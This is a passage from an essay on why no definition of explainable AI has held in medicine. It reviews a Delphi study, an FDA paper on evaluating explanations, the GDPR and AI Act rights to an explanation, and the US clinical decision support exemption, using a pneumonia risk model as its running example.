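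Kyrimi, McLachlan and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable AI*, tried to reach a definition for medicine through a Delphi study, a survey of experts in which researchers revise the questions between rounds based on the answers. They invited 135 people, and 39 took part, mostly clinicians and AI developers, with a smaller group of psychologists, philosophers and other theorists. Only 18 took part in both rounds. None of the 17 invited regulators replied, and the study did not include patients.

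In the first round, participants rated fragments of published definitions. Many objected that no single definition was possible, because what counts as an explanation depends on who needs it and why. Kyrimi and colleagues then proposed a more abstract definition, in which an explanation is an output that helps users achieve their purpose. In the second round, 69 per cent of participants rated their agreement with this definition at 5 or 6 on a seven-point scale.

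One participant complained that the definition did not distinguish an explanation from a prediction. This is a serious fault, because the score of 0.15 helps a doctor decide what to do and so would count as its own explanation. Kyrimi and colleagues also list increasing trust in the model as a possible purpose, and the false sentence about asthma might do that very well.

They then used the participants' comments to write their final definition. It describes an explanation as a tool that gives a user insight into how the model works, what its developers designed it to do and why it produced a particular output. For the pneumonia patient, the information about design could be the most useful part. A doctor who knew that the model was built to predict deaths under usual care would have reason not to rely on it to send people home. But the panel never voted on this wording, so the 69 per cent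 does not measure agreement with it.

The panel also rated 18 qualities of a good explanation. Kyrimi and colleagues classed a quality as critical if at least 80 per cent of participants rated it important.

| Quality | Rated important | Class |
|---|---|---|
| Fits its purpose | 97% | Critical |
| Comprehensible | 94% | Critical |
| Informative | 94% | Critical |
| States uncertainty | 91% | Critical |
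| Faithful | 84% | Critical |
| Causal | 72% | Desirable |
| Answers "why x and not y?" | 72% | Desirable |
| Counterfactual | 66% | Desirable |

Only 32 people took part in the second round, so the gap between fitting the purpose and being faithful is four people. "Faithful" here meant matching the model's inputs and outputs, which a lookup table could do without showing how the model works. Some developers rated causal explanations lower because they are hard to produce, and Kyrimi and colleagues concluded that causality should count as critical where it is achievable. The ratings therefore reflect both what would make an explanation good and what developers can currently provide.

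### Criteria and requirements

Four researchers at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) wrote *Evaluating Explainability*, which is not FDA policy. They define explainability as a model's ability to translate its internal reasoning into a form that people can understand, but most of the paper is about measuring it. They score consistency, plausibility, fidelity (or faithfulness) and usefulness separately. Consistency means that an explanation stays much the same after a small change to the input, such as a slight rotation of the image. Separate scores are better than a single one because a heat map can match a tumour's outline and still misrepresent the network's reasoning.

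But they test plausibility before fidelity, which could remove the explanations that engineers most need. Suppose a network identifies sick patients from text in the background of a scan. A faithful method would highlight the text and fail the plausibility test, so the researchers would drop it before any doctor saw its results. The paper uses much the same example to show that the two qualities differ. The paper sets no pass marks, so developers could avoid the problem by choosing a lenient one for plausibility.

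The word "plausibility" has also changed meaning. In this paper it means agreement with what experts would mark on the image, while Rizzo and colleagues use it for agreement with the user's understanding of the model. If a radiologist knows that the network uses background text, a map that highlights that text is plausible only in the second sense.

In *Defining Explainable AI for Requirements Analysis*, Sheh and Monteath (2018) start from what an application needs and sort explanations along three dimensions. Source is whether an explanation's information comes from the process that made the decision or from a separate method that observes it. Scope is whether the explanation aims to justify particular decisions or to teach someone how the model behaves in general. Depth is how much of the model's history the explanation covers, as the pneumonia example illustrates.

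| Depth | What the doctor learns |
|---|---|
| Which inputs the model used | Oxygen and asthma |
| How it used them | Asthma multiplied the risk by 0.6 |
| How it came to use them that way | Past patients with asthma went to intensive care |

Sheh and Monteath think researchers have largely neglected the deepest level, the one this doctor needs. A hospital buying a model could use the three dimensions to write down what it expects from the supplier.

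The approach is too permissive as a definition. If a service robot does something surprising, Sheh and Monteath think an explanation the user will accept may be better than a true one. Where a company has to comply with the law, they require the true reason. Whoever specifies the application therefore decides whether its explanations have to be true, and a hospital could decide that reassuring its patients was enough. Sheh and Monteath also suggest that explanations for legal compliance may need the least attention to presentation, because their readers are willing to work to understand them, but European law has since developed differently.

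### The European right to an explanation

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions about them (Article 15(1)(h)). The word "explanation" appears only in recital 71, part of the introductory text, which helps courts interpret the law but is not binding. Doshi-Velez and Kim wrote in 2017 that the EU would require explanations, but lawyers disagreed about whether the GDPR did. The EU's Court of Justice largely settled the matter in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22, 2025).

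A mobile phone operator refused a woman, whom the Court calls CK, a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. Dun & Bradstreet told her that it had given certain social and demographic data "equal weighting", and argued that the rest was a trade secret. A court in Vienna appointed an expert, who thought CK should receive the mathematical formula and the value assigned to her for each factor. The expert also wanted the company to provide a list of scores calculated by the same rule in the year surrounding her assessment, so that she could check its answer.

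The CJEU required an explanation that was easier to read. Its press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), states that a company must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that people can understand which of their data it used and how. It may be appropriate to tell them how different data would have changed the result. Supplying an algorithm is not enough, and *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025) notes that describing every step isn't either. A company that claims the information is a trade secret must give it to a regulator or court, which decides how much the person may see.

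A hospital might meet this standard by telling the pneumonia patient, "The program used your oxygen level and your asthma. Without asthma, it would have recommended admission." This explanation could help a patient without asthma spot the mistake in their records. It would not tell a patient with asthma anything about intensive care, because the ruling concerns how the company used the person's own data.

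The patient may not have this right, because it is limited to decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal or similarly significant effects. The right would probably apply if the program sent people home without any doctor's judgement, but not if a doctor really weighed the score against other evidence. In an earlier credit case, the CJEU treated the score as the decision because the lender relied on it heavily. It is uncertain how far that reasoning extends to a doctor who nearly always follows a program.

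### The EU's AI Act

The AI Act places further duties on suppliers of "high-risk" systems, a category that includes many AI medical devices. Under Article 13, a system must be transparent enough for its deployer, such as a hospital, to interpret the output and use it appropriately. The supplier's instructions must cover matters such as accuracy and known risks, but must include information for explaining the output only "where applicable".

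A hospital can interpret a score of 0.15 correctly, as the death rate among similar patients who received usual care, without knowing how the model computed it. Here, that interpretation would have been enough to show that the hospital should not use the score to send people home. Some papers imply that the requirement is stricter than it is. Kyrimi and colleagues, for example, infer from the high-risk status of medical AI that experts must be able to retrace a machine's decision.

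Under Article 86, people who believe a decision based on a system's output has significantly harmed their health, safety or rights can ask the deployer for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. This right is broader than the GDPR's because it applies even if a doctor was involved in the decision. But it covers only systems listed in the Act's Annex III, which include programs for triage in emergency care but not diagnostic devices in general. The pneumonia patient might therefore have a right to an explanation, while someone whose X-ray a program misread might not.

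Suppliers do not yet have to comply with Article 13. *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027* (Mills, 2026) reports that an amending law delayed the high-risk duties for Annex III systems by 16 months, to 2 December 2027. The duties for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices, start in August 2028. *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (Raposo, 2026) argues that the amendments were mostly cosmetic and only bought time.

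It is less clear when Article 86 will apply. The original Act set its start date at 2 August 2026, and the delay may not cover it because it is outside the chapter that contains the high-risk duties. But the right it grants depends on the high-risk list, so people may struggle to use it before the rules for listed systems apply.

### The American exemption

In the United States, whether software counts as a medical device depends partly on a condition about explanation. In 2016, Congress exempted some programs that support clinical decisions from the definition. To qualify, a program must let a health professional independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that the professional need not rely primarily on the program. The exemption does not cover programs that analyse medical images or advise patients directly.

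The readable pneumonia model arguably meets the review condition, because a doctor can look at its four risks and question the asthma column. A neural network that gave identical advice might not meet it. However, the "basis" for a recommendation could mean the calculation or the evidence behind it, and a doctor who could review only the calculation would not learn that the asthma patients had received intensive care. The FDA's guidance has encouraged developers to describe both, including the data they used and the results of clinical testing.

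The FDA revised this guidance in January 2026. It said it did not intend to enforce the device rules against some programs that give a single recommendation, as long as only one option is clinically appropriate and the program meets the other conditions. Professionals must still be able to review the basis for the advice.

Most AI devices that the FDA authorises are for radiology, so they cannot use the exemption. The FDA judges those devices on evidence that they are safe and effective, and by law it can authorise them even if a doctor cannot review the basis of each result. The European and American rules therefore differ in whom they serve and in what must be explained.

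| Rule | Who it serves | What they should be able to understand | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 15(1)(h) | The person affected | Which of their data the system used, and how | Solely automated decisions |
| AI Act, Article 13 | The deployer | What the output means and how to use it | High-risk systems |
| AI Act, Article 86 | The person affected | The system's role and the main elements of the decision | Annex III systems |
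| US device exemption | A health professional | The basis for the recommendation | No image analysis or advice to patients |

### Why no definition has held

The definitions cover explanations of different things. Rizzo and colleagues define explanations of a model, while Article 86 requires an explanation of a decision. Patients and doctors often want to know about the disease. *Explainable AI in healthcare* (2025) argues that current methods can describe how a model works but are limited in explaining the biological causes behind its predictions. A definition that fits explanations of the model, the decision or the disease will exclude good answers about the other two.

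An explanation complete enough to check is also hard to understand. In CK's case, the expert wanted her to have enough information to verify the company's answer, but few customers could use a formula and a year of other people's scores. The CJEU's shorter explanation is easier to understand, but CK would have to take more of it on trust. Rizzo and colleagues treat completeness and ease of understanding as two components of plausibility, which does not help when improving one makes the other worse.

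Faithfulness and plausibility conflict whenever a model has learned something that experts would reject. A definition that requires both would exclude every explanation of the pneumonia model's use of asthma, because the faithful one is implausible.

The purposes of explanation also differ between fields. A loan refusal is the lender's own decision, so an accurate account of the lender's rules and the applicant's data may completely explain it. Pneumonia exists whether or not a program detects it, so no account of the program can explain why someone is ill. Lenders also have to worry about manipulation. Lipton points out that borrowers can improve their credit scores by requesting higher credit limits, which does not make them any more able to repay. A lender may therefore have reasons to keep its explanation vague that a hospital does not. Some researchers who study the internal mechanisms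 of language models accept only an unbroken causal account of the network, which would be useless to most borrowers and patients.

*Stakeholders in Explainable AI* (2018) traces the lack of consensus to separate communities whose concerns are broadly compatible but not identical. "Broadly compatible" is too optimistic for cases like CK's, where one side wanted to inspect the score and the other wanted to keep the method secret.

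Researchers could avoid some of the confusion without first agreeing on what an explanation is. *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare* (Donoso-Guzmán, Kacafírková and colleagues, 2025), which covers 82 user studies, attributes the lack of an agreed way to evaluate explanations partly to researchers who keep redefining the qualities to measure instead of reusing earlier definitions.

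### Three responses

One response is to keep a single definition with blanks for the user and the task. The abstract definition that Kyrimi and colleagues tried in their second round had this form, but it did not specify a target or require truth. A better version might be "An explanation is a true account of [target] that enables [user] to do [task]." Under this definition, the score of 0.15 would no longer count as its own explanation, and the false sentence about asthma would not count as an explanation for any user. It would also cover the multiplication, the infected lung and the hospital's tests.

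This definition is not neutral, however, because it makes the user's understanding part of what an explanation is, as Räz and colleagues do. Freiesleben and König would object that an account can explain a score even if a particular reader can't follow it. What the definition requires also depends mostly on how its blanks are filled in, so two people could accept it and still disagree about every case.

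Another response is to recognise several separate concepts, as Ploug and Holm do. Causability could be one concept and faithfulness to the model another. This would discourage people from treating evidence about one as evidence about the other, as when a developer shows that doctors like a heat map and concludes that the map describes the network. But it is hard to know how many concepts to recognise. Sheh and Monteath's three dimensions already give eight combinations, without distinguishing doctors from patients. Separate concepts may also hide shared facts, such as the origin of the asthma factor, which matters to the doctor, the patient and the developer.

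The last option is to stop using the word "explanation" and say something narrower. Rudin, for example, would call a simple model that imitates a black box a summary of its predictions. A developer could report that switching off the asthma input raises the score by 0.10, or that a heat map's brightest point falls inside the tumour in half of cases. Other people can test these specific claims, unlike the vague claim that "our system is explainable".

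But narrower words can be ambiguous too. Kyrimi and colleagues' panel used "faithful" to mean matching inputs and outputs, while *Evaluating Explainability* uses "fidelity" for agreement with the model's internal mechanisms. Narrower words also won't stop patients from asking why. A law that gave patients a right to a feature attribution would be tied to one kind of method and could be out of date before it took effect.

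Narrow terms suit technical reports, where authors can define them and readers can check the numbers. Laws and conversations with patients need a broader word, and a definition with blanks works better there if it requires the explanation to be true and names the target. Narrow terms can fill in the blanks. Someone still has to choose the target, and that choice can matter more than the wording. If the hospital chose only the model's computation as the target, it could give the doctor a true and understandable account of how asthma lowered the score, and the doctor might still send the patient home.
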